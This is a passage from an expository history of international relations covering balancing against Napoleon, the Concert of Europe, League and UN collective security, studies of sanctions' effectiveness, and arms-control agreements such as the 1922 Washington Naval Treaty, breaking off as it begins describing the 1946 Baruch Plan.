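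Whiteneck disputes Rosecrance and Lo's reading of the sequence of events. Their account starts in 1798. He starts in 1792 and finds that the great powers usually fought first and made terms with France only after a crushing defeat. He regards Austria after Austerlitz and Russia after Friedland as beaten states that returned to the coalition when they could. He also argues that Spain had no free choice when France threatened it with invasion.

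He also thinks that British leadership determined whether continental states resisted, and illustrates this with a small game. France can offer a state rewards or threaten it, and the state can join the coalition or stay out. France does better by threatening, whatever the state does. If Britain is inactive, joining is the threatened state's worst outcome and staying out is its second worst, so it stays out. If Britain provides money, ships and troops, joining is the state's best outcome and staying out is its worst, so it joins.

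The conclusion follows directly from these rankings, which Whiteneck chose rather than measured. The war of 1809 fits it poorly, because Britain had an army in Portugal and was subsidising Austria, yet Russia was formally on the French side and Prussia stayed neutral. (Whiteneck wrongly has Prussia declaring war alongside Austria that year.) British money enabled states that wanted to fight to do so, but it could not persuade a state that expected to lose. Napoleon's disaster in Russia did more than any subsidy to change that expectation.

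Schweller (1994) argues in *Bandwagoning for Profit* that balancing and bandwagoning are not true opposites. He says states balance to keep what they have but usually bandwagon to get something they want, so a state may join a conqueror that has never threatened it. He would call giving in to a threat capitulation, so by his definition many of Whiteneck's defeated states did not bandwagon.

Bavaria is a better example for Schweller. In a treaty of August 1805, it promised Napoleon 20,000 troops, and he agreed to increase "the power and splendour of the House of Bavaria". The treaty came more than three months before Austria's defeat at Austerlitz, although Whiteneck treats Bavaria's place in the French system as a result of that defeat. Greed was probably not Bavaria's only motive. Austria had tried to acquire it twice in the previous thirty years and invaded it that September.

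The settlement at Tilsit in 1807 mixed force and reward. Napoleon had just beaten the Russians, but he encouraged the tsar to expand into Finland and the Ottoman Empire. The Prussian minister Hardenberg suggested that Prussia join the two emperors in an alliance against Britain and help redraw the map of Europe. Napoleon refused and broke up Prussia.

Schweller concludes that Napoleon created the last coalition by attacking states that were ready to work with him. He deposed the king of Spain, an ally, in 1808 and invaded Russia, another ally, in 1812. If Schweller is right, a more patient hegemon might have kept its neighbours divided for much longer, and the victory of 1814 owed a good deal to Napoleon's mistakes. Sceptics could build a stronger argument on this than on the number of failed coalitions.

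Much of the disagreement is over what counts as balancing. Levy and Thompson's statistical finding that great powers tend to ally against the leading land power fits the period well, since some of them were nearly always trying to form an alliance against France. Rosecrance and Lo are closer to the truth if balancing means that all the main powers resist at once, which happened only after France had lost its largest army.

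### A council of the great powers

Political scientists commonly expect a winning alliance to fall apart because its members argue over the spoils and begin to fear one another. Davis's *Victims of Success?* tested this on victorious great-power coalitions from 1814 to 1945 and found that only the alliance against Nazi Germany fitted the prediction, and only partly. The coalition against Napoleon became a standing arrangement for managing Europe, which historians call the Concert of Europe.

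Its members first had to decide what to do with France. The first settlement, the *Treaty of Paris, May 30, 1814*, was mild, partly because, according to its preamble, France was back under "the paternal government of her kings". After Waterloo the terms were harsher. France returned to its borders of 1790, owed 700 million francs, and had to pay for an occupation by up to 150,000 foreign troops for as long as five years.

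Prussia, the Netherlands and some smaller German states wanted to take much more land from France. Castlereagh opposed them because he expected France to recover whatever the allies did, and thought a dismembered France would seek revenge. He preferred to rest Europe's security "on what all the Powers will stand to" (quoted in Davis). The tsar also wanted to keep France strong, because he thought some remaining fear of it would stop Austria and Prussia from acting independently in central Europe.

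The four victors also renewed their alliance in November 1815 and agreed to hold further meetings. In 1818 the occupation of France ended early and France joined the group as its fifth member. The group had no charter or permanent staff, and the encyclopedia entry *Concert of Europe* calls it "as much a state of mind as a formal organization". The great powers settled serious disputes at conferences and did not expect to take territory from each other.

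When one power seemed likely to break these rules, the others jointly pressured it. Schroeder, in *International politics, peace, and war, 1815-1914*, calls this "grouping" and distinguishes it from balancing. He doubts that balancing could have worked in the most important crises, because Britain and Russia were stronger and much harder to attack than Austria, Prussia or France. A coalition of the weaker three could not have forced either to do much.

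In the crisis of 1840, grouping worked against a great power, France. The ruler of Egypt, nominally a vassal of the Ottoman sultan, had defeated the sultan's armies. France sympathised with the Egyptian ruler, but Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia agreed to rescue the sultan without France. The French government prepared for war, apparently as a bluff, but backed down when the four powers stayed united. Austria and Prussia helped it do so without humiliation.

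France could have blocked the rescue if the Concert had required unanimity. In the early 1820s, Britain objected to a general right to suppress revolutions, but Austria still put down the revolts in Naples and Piedmont, and France invaded Spain. The Concert was therefore looser than strict consensus, since a power that disagreed could stand aside without leaving while the others acted.

Restraining Russia was harder. In 1829 it defeated the Ottomans, and its army reached Adrianople, close enough to threaten Constantinople. It then signed a peace that increased its influence but kept the sultan on his throne. Schroeder considers this a clear break with eighteenth-century habits, when a victor would probably have started a partition. But Russian ministers had concluded that a weak Ottoman neighbour suited them better than a partition in which the other powers would demand shares, so it's difficult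 to tell whether the Concert restrained Russia or only asked for what Russia already preferred.

The longer record is more impressive. No two great powers fought each other between 1815 and 1854. In the 39 years before 1792, by comparison, they had fought the Seven Years' War, a naval war during the American Revolution and a short war over Bavaria. Scholars have offered several explanations for the change:

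- Schroeder thinks governments had learned from a generation of war that expansion would not make them safe.
- Slantchev (2005), in *Territory and Commitment*, argues that what states wanted need not have changed. The settlement gave each power benefits in line with its military strength, so those able to overturn it had no reason to, and those who might oppose a change had reason to do so.
- Jennifer Mitzen's *Power in Concert* stresses public meetings. A government that had justified its policy in front of the others felt less free to abandon it.

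In the late 1990s, by contrast, Korina Kagan called the Concert a myth after studying how the powers behaved over the Ottoman Empire between 1821 and 1841. Her objection is strongest for cases like 1829, where self-interest is enough to explain restraint, and weaker for Belgium. The Belgians revolted against the Dutch king in 1830 and broke up a state that the victors had created as a barrier to France. A conference in London eventually agreed on an independent Belgium, which all five powers guaranteed, and the area stayed at peace until 1914.

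Weaker peoples often suffered under this peace. Russia crushed a Polish revolt in 1831 without foreign intervention, and in 1846 Austria annexed Cracow, the last self-governing part of Poland. Schroeder describes the order that replaced Napoleon's as a double hegemony, with Britain dominant in western Europe and Russia in the east. Other states could tolerate it because the two powers seldom used their full strength and left them smaller spheres of influence.

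### How the Concert frayed

The arrangements of 1815 could change to some extent, but from 1819 the Austrian chancellor Metternich and his allies used them mainly to suppress liberal and national movements. Schroeder thinks this left the system able to manage crises but unable to solve the problems behind them. It also led reformers to see the treaties as a tool of repression. Revolutions across much of the continent in 1848 drove Metternich from office and brought a nephew of Napoleon to power in France. As Napoleon III, he wanted to revise the 1815 settlement.

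The peacemakers had also left the Ottoman Empire out of the settlement, so the powers had no agreed rules for handling its decline. In 1853 Russia demanded recognition as the protector of the empire's Orthodox Christians. The other four powers drafted a compromise at a conference in Vienna. Russia accepted it, but the sultan insisted on changes. Davis thinks early British and French support had encouraged him to take a hard line. The sultan went to war in October, and Britain and France joined him in March 1854.

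Slantchev's explanation fits this breakdown fairly well, because Napoleon III expected to gain from upsetting the order, and the incentives to uphold it no longer worked for every state. Schroeder's is also compatible with it, because few of the men in charge by 1853 had held office during the wars against Napoleon, and they may not have absorbed the lessons their predecessors learned from them.

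Austria sided with the western powers in the Crimean War, although a Russian army had helped it defeat a Hungarian revolt only five years earlier. Russia did not forgive Austria. Before the war, Russian opposition had been critical in stopping Prussia from taking territory in Schleswig and Holstein, two duchies under the Danish king. When Prussia and Austria invaded the duchies in 1864, Russia, weakened by the war and hostile to Austria, now preferred a strong Prussia, and no great power came to Denmark's aid.

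## The League of Nations, the United Nations and aggression by strong states

The founders of the League of Nations, which began work in 1920, wanted no state to be left alone again as Denmark had been in 1864. Under the Concert of Europe, the great powers had decided in each crisis whether and how to act. The League's members promised in advance to act against any member that went to war in breach of the League's founding treaty, the Covenant.

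If an aggressor believes such a promise, it expects to face every member and has good reason not to attack. But the members have to agree on who the aggressor is and oppose it even if it is a friend. In the earlier example of six states facing a hegemon, each state joined to save its own independence, whereas a League member might have to join when only a distant country's independence was at stake.

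### The League's rules and Manchuria

Article 16 of the League Covenant required members to cut off trade and finance with an aggressor at once. The Council, a small body with the great powers as permanent members, could only recommend military action. Most decisions needed the consent of every state at the meeting, which could include the accused. The exception was formal reports on a dispute, where the parties' votes did not count.

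The League had some success with small states. When Greek troops entered Bulgaria in 1925, the Council told Greece to withdraw and pay compensation, and Greece did both. Two years earlier, Italy had shelled and occupied the Greek island of Corfu, yet Greece had to pay Italy.

In September 1931 the Japanese army began to occupy Manchuria, in north-eastern China. In October the League's Council voted 13 to 1 for Japan to withdraw, but Japan cast the opposing vote, so the resolution had no legal force. In February 1933 the Assembly, in which all members sat, condemned the occupation by 42 to 1 under a procedure that did not count the votes of the parties to the dispute. Japan left the League and kept Manchuria. No member imposed sanctions. The United States and the Soviet Union, both well placed to put pressure on Japan, did not belong to the League, and Britain did not want a naval war in Asia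 during a financial crisis.

### Abyssinia, 1935 and 1936

Ethiopia was a League member when Italy set out to conquer it. *Documents Relating to the Italo-Ethiopian Conflict* (1936), a Canadian government publication that reprints many of the League's papers on the crisis, shows that the League had plenty of warning. Italian and Ethiopian troops clashed at the wells of Walwal in December 1934. Ethiopia asked for arbitration and appealed to the Council in January and March 1935, while Italy shipped soldiers to its East African colonies. The Council left the two governments to negotiate, and Italy invaded on 3 October.

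The League then moved quickly, and by 10 October both the Council and the Assembly had found Italy guilty of breaking the Covenant. Austria and Hungary dissented but could not block sanctions, because the Assembly only recommended that members coordinate the sanctions Article 16 already obliged each of them to impose. Haiti's delegate warned the other delegates that "one day we may be somebody's Ethiopia".

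Over the next nine days, a committee of member governments adopted these measures:

- an end to arms embargoes against Ethiopia and a ban on arms sales to Italy;
- a ban on loans and credit to Italy;
- a ban on imports from Italy, apart from gold and silver;
- a ban on selling Italy transport animals, rubber, tin, aluminium, iron ore, scrap iron and several metals used in alloys;
- a promise to help members that lost trade as a result.

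The trade bans took effect on 18 November. By the end of January nearly every member of the coalition of more than fifty states was applying the sanctions, and the Canadian collection lists only Albania, Austria, Hungary and Paraguay as having done nothing. But the historian Strang (2024) estimates in *Collective failure* that the boycott of Italian goods would have taken about a year to exhaust Italy's foreign currency, and the war lasted seven months.

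The list barred members from selling Italy iron ore but not steel, and Spain's delegate complained about this. France's delegate answered that an embargo on steel, oil or copper would fail because League members did not control the whole supply, while the ore ban would at least force Italy to buy expensive steel. On 2 November the Canadian delegate, Walter Riddell, proposed adding oil, coal, iron and steel to the list. The committee agreed in principle but set no date. A month later the Canadian government announced that Riddell had expressed only a personal opinion.

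Oil mattered most, because Italy had almost none and was fighting with aircraft, tanks and lorries. In February 1936 a committee of experts estimated that Italy had two and a half to three months' supply in stock, and that even a universal embargo would take three to three and a half months to become fully effective. An embargo by only the participating states would just raise the price Italy paid, but it would work if the United States also held its sales to the level of earlier years, when it had supplied less than 7% of Italy's oil.

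American help was doubtful. Strang reports that American oil shipments to Italy rose fivefold, and that President Roosevelt could not stop them under neutrality law. According to The Nation's *Do Sanctions Work?*, the Senate refused to give him that power.

The economic historian Cristiano Ristuccia tested the experts' conclusion against Italian industrial statistics in *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (2000). He found that Italy could have survived a coal embargo as long as Germany kept supplying coal, but was vulnerable to an oil embargo that included fuel oil and refinery residues. The League could have succeeded if the United States had only returned its exports to peacetime levels.

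Success here means making the war too expensive for Italy to continue. *1935 Sanctions Against Italy*, an earlier draft of Ristuccia's study, assumes that the Italian army already had enough supplies to defeat Ethiopia whatever the League did short of fighting. It also repeats a story from Hitler's interpreter, who said Mussolini told Hitler in 1938 that an oil embargo would have forced him out of Ethiopia within a week. The experts' figures for Italy's stocks make that hard to believe. They also suggest that timing was critical. An embargo that began with the other sanctions in November 1935 might have taken full effect by early March. One that began when the experts reported, on 12 February, would have taken full effect on about 12 May at the earliest, a week after Italian troops entered the Ethiopian capital, Addis Ababa.

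Fear of war, as well as doubts about effectiveness, delayed the oil embargo. Samuel Hoare, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament that "Italy would regard the oil embargo as a military sanction" (Hansard, 1935). He was confident that Britain would win a war with Italy, but feared that it would have to fight without the other powers' full support. France wanted to keep Italy as a partner against Germany.

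Hoare and the French premier, Pierre Laval, therefore looked for a deal. Under their plan of December 1935, Ethiopia would give Italy part of the northern province of Tigre and territory in the east and south-east, in exchange for a port and a strip of land leading to it. Italy would also have exclusive economic rights across a large zone of southern Ethiopia. Newspapers revealed the plan, causing an outcry in Britain, where the government had just won an election on a promise to support the League. Hoare resigned on 18 December, and the plan was abandoned. His successor, Anthony Eden, proposed oil sanctions again on 2 March 1936, but Ristuccia writes that opponents in the British and French cabinets blocked them. Five days later German troops marched into the demilitarised Rhineland, and Ethiopia became a secondary concern.

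Britain could also have closed the Suez Canal, which carried Italy's troops and supplies to East Africa. The *Constantinople Convention, 1888* required the canal to stay open to all ships in war and peace. In June 1935 one member of Parliament suggested that the Covenant overrode this requirement, since League members had agreed to cancel any obligations inconsistent with the Covenant (Hansard, 1935). The legal question was open, but the danger of war was again the greater obstacle. In April 1936 an Italian senator threatened to answer "warlike acts" in kind, according to *The Suez Canal*, a report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. The day after Addis Ababa fell, a member of Parliament again proposed closing the canal, and another asked whether this would not lead to a European war. Hansard (1936) does not give a clear answer from the minister.

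The League voted to end sanctions on Italy in July 1936. Italy had used poison gas against soldiers and civilians, and Strang puts Ethiopian deaths in the hundreds of thousands. Britain and France had tried to keep both the League and Italy's friendship, but failed to keep either.

The coalition against Italy's invasion of Ethiopia formed within weeks and mostly held together, but it failed because its leading members would not risk a war with Italy. That is a serious weakness of collective security. But Italy was much weaker than its opponents, so the failure does not prove, as sceptics often claim, that coalitions cannot stop a strong aggressor.

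### The alliance against Germany and Japan

The coalition that defeated Germany, Italy and Japan formed outside the League. Britain and France declared war when Germany invaded Poland in September 1939, but the Soviet Union kept to its pact with Hitler, and the United States stayed neutral. Germany conquered Poland, Norway, the Low Countries and France before the Soviet Union or the United States joined the coalition. Both joined in 1941, the Soviet Union after Germany invaded it and the United States after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

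On 1 January 1942, the governments of 26 countries promised to use their full resources and make no separate peace. The main allies kept that promise in Europe, although Stalin suspected Britain and the United States of delaying their invasion of France so that Germany and the Soviet Union would exhaust each other. The economic historian Mark Harrison estimates that the Allies produced about twice as much as the Axis in 1942, and the gap widened after that.

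The Allied victory in the Second World War was the most complete of any coalition in this history, but it came late. Estimates of the war's dead run from about 60 million to more than 80 million, including some 27 million Soviet citizens. The victors removed the governments of Germany and Japan and occupied both countries. The war also left two superpowers, the United States and the Soviet Union, facing each other across Europe. Poland, whose independence Britain and France had gone to war to defend, came under Soviet control.

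### Collective security with a veto

The victors of the Second World War designed the United Nations in 1945 to rely on their own power. The Security Council can order sanctions and authorise force, and its decisions bind every member. A resolution needs nine of fifteen votes (until 1965, seven of eleven), and any of the five permanent members can veto it. These are the United States, Britain, France, China and Russia, which took over the Soviet seat. A small state can no longer block action alone, as it could in the League, but the Council cannot act against a permanent member or a state that one of them protects.

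The Charter's drafters deliberately accepted the veto because the great powers would not have joined an organisation that could order a war against them, and such an order would have meant another world war. If a veto blocks the Council, the General Assembly can recommend action by a two-thirds vote, but it cannot compel states to take it.

| Crisis | What the Security Council did | What happened |
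|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950 | Recommended military help for the South | An American-led force saved South Korea |
| Suez, 1956 | Britain and France vetoed a call for restraint | They and Israel withdrew under American pressure |
| Hungary, 1956 | The Soviet Union vetoed a call for it to withdraw | Soviet troops stayed |
| Iraq's attack on Iran, 1980 | Called for an end to the fighting, but not for Iraq to withdraw | The war lasted eight years |
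| Iraq's conquest of Kuwait, 1990 | Imposed sanctions, then authorised force | A coalition drove Iraq out |
| American-led invasion of Iraq, 2003 | Never voted on a resolution authorising it | The invasion went ahead |
| Russia's invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | Russia vetoed a call for it to withdraw | Russia continued the war |

The Council could act on Korea because the Soviet delegate happened to be absent. He had been boycotting meetings since January 1950 because the Chinese Nationalists still held China's seat after the Communists had won the civil war. When North Korea invaded the South in June, the resolution recommending military help received exactly the seven votes it needed. After the Soviet delegate returned in August, the Council could do little more. Sixteen states sent combat troops, though the United States provided most of them.

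The coalition had driven the North Koreans back by October, but it then advanced towards the Chinese border, and China entered the war. More than two million people died before the armistice of 1953. The coalition saved South Korea but could not impose its will on China, and the armistice left the two Koreas divided close to where they had been before the war.

Kuwait was a much easier case because Iraq was a regional power with no protector on the Council. The Soviet Union wanted good relations with the West, and China abstained. The Council imposed sanctions four days after the invasion of August 1990. When Iraq had still not left after five months of near-total embargo, a coalition of more than thirty countries attacked and expelled the Iraqi army in six weeks. The United States sent over half a million troops, and other governments, mainly Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Japan and Germany, paid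 most of the American costs. The United States also used punishments to hold the diplomatic coalition together, cutting aid to Yemen after it voted against the use of force.

Britain and France, both permanent members of the Security Council, attacked Egypt in 1956, in secret agreement with Israel, after Egypt had nationalised the Suez Canal. They used their vetoes to block the Council from acting. The General Assembly demanded a ceasefire by 64 votes to 5, but American financial pressure had more effect. Britain was losing its currency reserves, and the United States refused to support a loan from the International Monetary Fund until Britain agreed to leave. The last British and French troops left in December.

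In the same weeks, the Soviet Union crushed an uprising in Hungary. The Assembly called on it to withdraw as well, but it ignored the call. The UN used the same procedure in both crises, so the different results probably reflect the leverage the United States had over its allies but not over the Soviet Union.

Russia's position in 2022 was similar. The UN General Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia leave Ukraine. Acting outside the UN, Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves and sent Ukraine weapons. With that help Ukraine prevented Russia from conquering the whole country, but three years later Russia still held about a fifth of it.

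These cases partly support the common view that international bodies can restrain weak and middling states but not the strongest. No vote in the League or the UN has forced the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia to give up a war. But an aggressor's weakness doesn't guarantee action. Italy was beatable in 1935, and the Council did not even ask Iraq to leave Iranian territory in 1980. Iraq was no stronger relative to the great powers in 1980 than in 1990. But Iran had little foreign support in 1980, as it was holding American diplomats hostage, while Iraq's conquest of Kuwait in 1990 threatened Saudi oil.

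The League of Nations and the United Nations have restrained aggressors when the strongest states wanted to do so and were willing to make the necessary sacrifices. This has made the two bodies useful for organising powerful states' efforts, but weak as a check on those states. The record could understate their value, since it leaves out any wars they deterred.

### Soft balancing against the United States

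Diplomacy might restrain the strongest state even if it cannot forbid a war. Political scientists call this possibility soft balancing, and four articles in the summer 2005 issue of the journal *International Security* debated it. Robert Pape defined it as the use of non-military tools to delay, frustrate and undermine aggressive American policies. For example, a state might refuse to let the United States use its bases, or use diplomatic procedure to delay a proposed war.

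In *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy*, T. V. Paul argued that other major powers did not form a military alliance against the United States because they did not expect it to conquer them. Some had nuclear weapons, and all benefited from American trade or protection. But they worried about its growing willingness to intervene alone, so they tried to deny it Security Council approval.

Paul's first case is NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999. Russia and China made clear they would veto any resolution authorising it, so NATO acted without one. A Russian envoy later helped persuade the Yugoslav leader to accept terms, and Russia got a place for its troops in the peacekeeping force. Paul concludes that soft balancing may influence a settlement even when it cannot prevent a war.

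In the Iraq crisis of 2002 and 2003, France, Germany and Russia persuaded the United States to return to the UN Security Council for further discussion before using force. They then refused to approve an invasion, and France and Germany delayed NATO's help for Turkey. The United States invaded anyway. Paul thinks the lack of UN approval led many potential allies to withhold troops. If so, the resistance made the war harder for the United States, even though it didn't prevent the invasion.

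In *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2005) reply that governments obstruct the United States for many ordinary reasons, including economic interest, regional security, disagreement over a policy, and domestic politics. They count an action as balancing only if the state would not have taken it had the United States been less powerful. They also look for signs that a government gave up something it valued to constrain American power.

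They find few such signs over Iraq:

- Germany's chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, was behind in the polls in 2002 and took a strong line against the war to win back left-wing voters.
- Turkey's government asked parliament to let American troops use its territory. More members voted for the motion than against it, but because of 19 abstentions it fell three votes short of the majority it needed.
- Russia had a $12 billion oil contract and about $8 billion in debts at stake in Iraq. It let France and Germany lead the opposition and kept cooperating with the United States elsewhere.
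- French leaders expected a long, bloody occupation that would increase terrorism.

Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander also rejected the idea in *Waiting for Balancing*. They pointed out that the other major powers had not increased their military spending much, and argued that soft balancing was indistinguishable from ordinary diplomatic friction. They thought the United States threatened only a few hostile regimes and terrorist groups, so most states had no reason to balance against it.

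Brooks and Wohlforth have the better evidence on motives, although France complicates their case because its president openly wanted other centres of power to offset the United States. Leaders can also have several motives at once. Motives matter for predictions because opposition to American power itself should grow whenever that power looks more dangerous, while opposition to one war should fade when that war ends. Neither side of the debate shows that diplomacy stopped the strongest state from doing something it was determined to do.

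### How often sanctions work

Sanctions are the main weapon of collective security short of war. The best-known count of their successes is in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by the economists Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. Its 1990 edition judged 40 of 115 cases since 1914 successful, or about a third. It scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the target did what those imposing the sanctions wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. It then multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. A case therefore needed at least 3 on both scales, but the sanctions did not have to be the only cause.

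In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), Pape reviewed the 40 successes and accepted only five, which would make the success rate about 4%. Of the other 35, he thought force had settled 18, the target had never conceded in eight, six were trade disputes, and three were impossible to judge. Elliott replied that governments often use sanctions and force together, so the use of force does not prove that the sanctions contributed nothing. Pape's rate is closer to the chance that sanctions can replace a war, while the higher rate is closer to the chance that they help.

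Sanctions are less likely to stop an attack than to achieve most other aims. The 2007 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* covers 204 cases and again finds success in about a third. The success rate was 51% for sanctions seeking a modest change of policy, but only 21% (four cases out of 19) for those meant to disrupt a military adventure. The book counts the pressure on Greece in 1925 and on Britain and France in 1956 as successes. In both cases, the target faced a much stronger opponent.

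Gabriel Felbermayr and colleagues introduced a newer source, the Global Sanctions Data Base, in 2020 with 729 cases from 1950 to 2016. They found that the success rate rose until 1995 and then fell. They judged success mainly from official statements and press reports, and governments that impose sanctions have a reason to claim success. Thomas Biersteker and colleagues studied the UN's targeted sanctions, such as asset freezes and arms embargoes. They judged that these sanctions changed the target's behaviour only about a tenth of the time, but limited what it could do in more than a quarter of cases.

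Hufbauer and his colleagues did not find that sanctions work better when more countries join. One reason may be that governments look for partners mainly when the task is hard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sanctions by one country succeed in 50% of easy cases and 10% of hard ones, while sanctions by a coalition succeed in 60% and 20%. If 80% of the cases countries take on alone are easy and 80% of coalition cases are hard, countries acting alone will succeed 42% of the time and coalitions 28%, even though coalitions do better in both kinds of case.

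Navin Bapat and Clifton Morgan used a larger set of cases in 2009 and found that sanctions by several countries did succeed more often than sanctions by one. Daniel Drezner had argued in 2000 that the main danger comes after countries agree to cooperate, when firms and governments are tempted to resume trade. He found that coalitions did better when an international organisation backed them, because the organisation could help keep members from backsliding.

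## Agreements to limit dangerous weapons

Sanctions and collective defence can restrain a state against its will, but an arms agreement needs the strongest party's consent. Each party must also believe that it can catch the others cheating. Even then, the agreement may change little, because governments often promise to do what they had already planned.

### Do treaties change what states do?

In 2022 Steven Hoffman, a scholar of global health law, and several colleagues published the first systematic synthesis of research on this question in the journal *PNAS*. Poirier and Hoffman summarised the results for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. The team collected 224 quantitative studies of treaties with more than two parties, covering the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance. One of the researchers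 told Nautilus that only about 82 of the studies gave enough detail for the team to combine their results. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. The team found no significant effect in the other five fields, and a few treaties seemed to do harm. For example, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, while a trade agreement was associated with less.

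Enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion, was the only design choice that seemed to help treaties outside trade and finance. Rules on complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties also tended to have weaker effects when more countries had negotiated them, perhaps because the drafters had to accommodate more objections.

These results support the sceptics' view that signing a treaty seldom changes much by itself, but they are less informative about weapons. The review covered only treaties with more than two parties, so it left out the main agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. It also pooled security treaties with human rights and environmental treaties when it tested enforcement and transparency, even though inspectors who count missiles may have more effect than a committee that reads governments' reports.

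The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has been in force since 1970. Six of 13 statistical studies found that its members were less likely than other states to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, and the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article from the American think tank CSIS, explains that the treaty's effect is hard to measure because governments choose whether to join, and those with no interest in a bomb lose little by signing.

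Suppose 80 of 100 hypothetical states do not want a bomb and all 80 sign a treaty banning it. Of the 20 that do want one, five sign and 15 do not. If 40% of each of these two groups start a weapons programme, two of the 85 members and six of the 15 non-members will have one. That is about 2% of members and 40% of non-members, even though the treaty had no effect.

In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to remove this distortion by comparing members of the treaty with non-members that they estimated had been about equally likely to ratify it, given their circumstances in a particular year. The chance that a state would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it. If those rates held for a decade, about half of the non-members would pursue a bomb, compared with about 11% of the members.

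The CSIS article describes this as the most credible statistical answer so far, but not proof. A government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide its intentions, so two states that look alike in the data may have very different aims. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that these hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their result.

Another study, summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, found that the non-proliferation regime discourages states from starting programmes but makes states that already have them less likely to abandon them. This too could be partly a selection effect, since a government that starts a programme despite the treaty is probably unusually determined.

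### Why inspection can prevent a deal

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that arms agreements are rare because inspectors would learn too much. A state could ease fears of cheating by letting the other side's inspectors go anywhere, but a visit to check that a base holds no banned missiles also shows how to attack the base. Inspection therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use the information than keep the deal.

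In their model, one state might secretly arm and another tries to detect it. If the would-be cheat does not admit inspectors, a deal is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

where λ is the chance that one period's secret effort produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the two states together save by having a deal, *G* is what the cheat gains if it succeeds, *k* is the cost of trying, and δ discounts the future as in Fearon's model of war. The left-hand side is the most that the cheat can lose, multiplied by the chance of discovery. The right-hand side is what it can expect to gain.

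Suppose that δ is again 0.9 and the whole future is worth 10. War now would give the monitoring state 7 and the other state 2, so a deal saves 1. If the other state first acquired the weapon, it could get 7, a gain of 5, but each attempt would reduce its payoff by 0.09. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success, a deal works only if the monitoring state detects at least 33% of failed attempts. The required detection rate rises to 59% if the chance of success is 15%, and to 88% if it is 20%.

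If spies and satellites cannot detect enough, the state has to admit inspectors, but what they can safely learn is also limited. On the same figures, with a 10% chance of success, no deal is possible if inspection raises the value of war to the monitoring state from 7 to more than 7.6. With a 20% chance of success, the limit falls to 7.1. Weapons that a state can build quickly therefore need closer inspection, even though inspectors can safely learn less that would be useful in a war.

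In 1951 a CIA report observed that more thorough inspection would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, while the similar SALT I talks succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by then could count missile silos without the other country's permission.

Intermediate-range missiles were harder to count because they were small and travelled on trucks. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", which the Soviet Union refused. American officials later realised that they could not accept such inspections either. The 1987 treaty allowed each side much narrower access. At one missile factory, for instance, inspectors used a sensor to check whether departing missiles were of a banned type without learning the design of permitted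 ones.

The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. But Coe and Vaynman chose these cases and did not count how often the trade-off they describe was the main obstacle to agreement. They suggest an outside inspector who reports only whether a state is complying. This could remove the trade-off if both sides trusted the inspector to keep everything else secret.

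### The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the United States, Britain and Japan scrap 66 warships, with a combined weight of almost 1.9 million tons. The treaty that followed in February 1922 kept most of his plan. It covered capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and gave each of its five members a ceiling:

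| Member | Capital ships, in tons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons and, with a few exceptions, nobody could start building one for ten years.

The need to save money made the deal possible, as Leicht pointed out about Britain. The Japanese navy was consuming about a third of its government's budget. Japan wanted 70% of American naval strength and settled for 60%. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which made Japan safer in its own waters. Hughes also knew that Tokyo would accept 60% if he held out, because American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams.

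The treaty needed no inspectors because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was sure that it would hear of any new one. Coe and Vaynman contrast this with the failure to limit armies and air forces. An airliner factory could quickly switch to bombers, and conscription gave a country a reserve of trained men that nobody could count as an army. France wanted inspections, but Britain refused them, partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had, which its naval minister called "the bareness of the cupboard". The British government feared that France would stop trusting its promise of help against Germany if French inspectors saw the shortage.

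Competition soon shifted to cruisers, because the treaty limited their size but not their number. A second agreement, signed in London in 1930, also covered cruisers. It enraged Japanese nationalists, and one of them shot the prime minister who had accepted it. Japan and Italy also built cruisers that were heavier than they admitted. Japan gave notice at the end of 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, after the United States and Britain would not grant it equality. The limits expired two years later, and in 1937 Japan began building a battleship almost twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed.

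The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 came early enough to stop an expensive naval arms race, and it held for nearly fifteen years. Its two leading members were equals and either could have kept building, so the treaty did not have to contain a stronger party. It preserved a ratio between the members' fleets for as long as that ratio suited all five governments. The members saved a great deal of money, but the United States entered the war in 1941 with weakly defended bases in the Philippines and Guam.

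### The Baruch Plan of 1946

When the United Nations began discussing atomic energy in June 1946, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had about nine. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American offer, which drew on a report by the diplomat Dean Acheson and a group of advisers that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Baruch proposed that:
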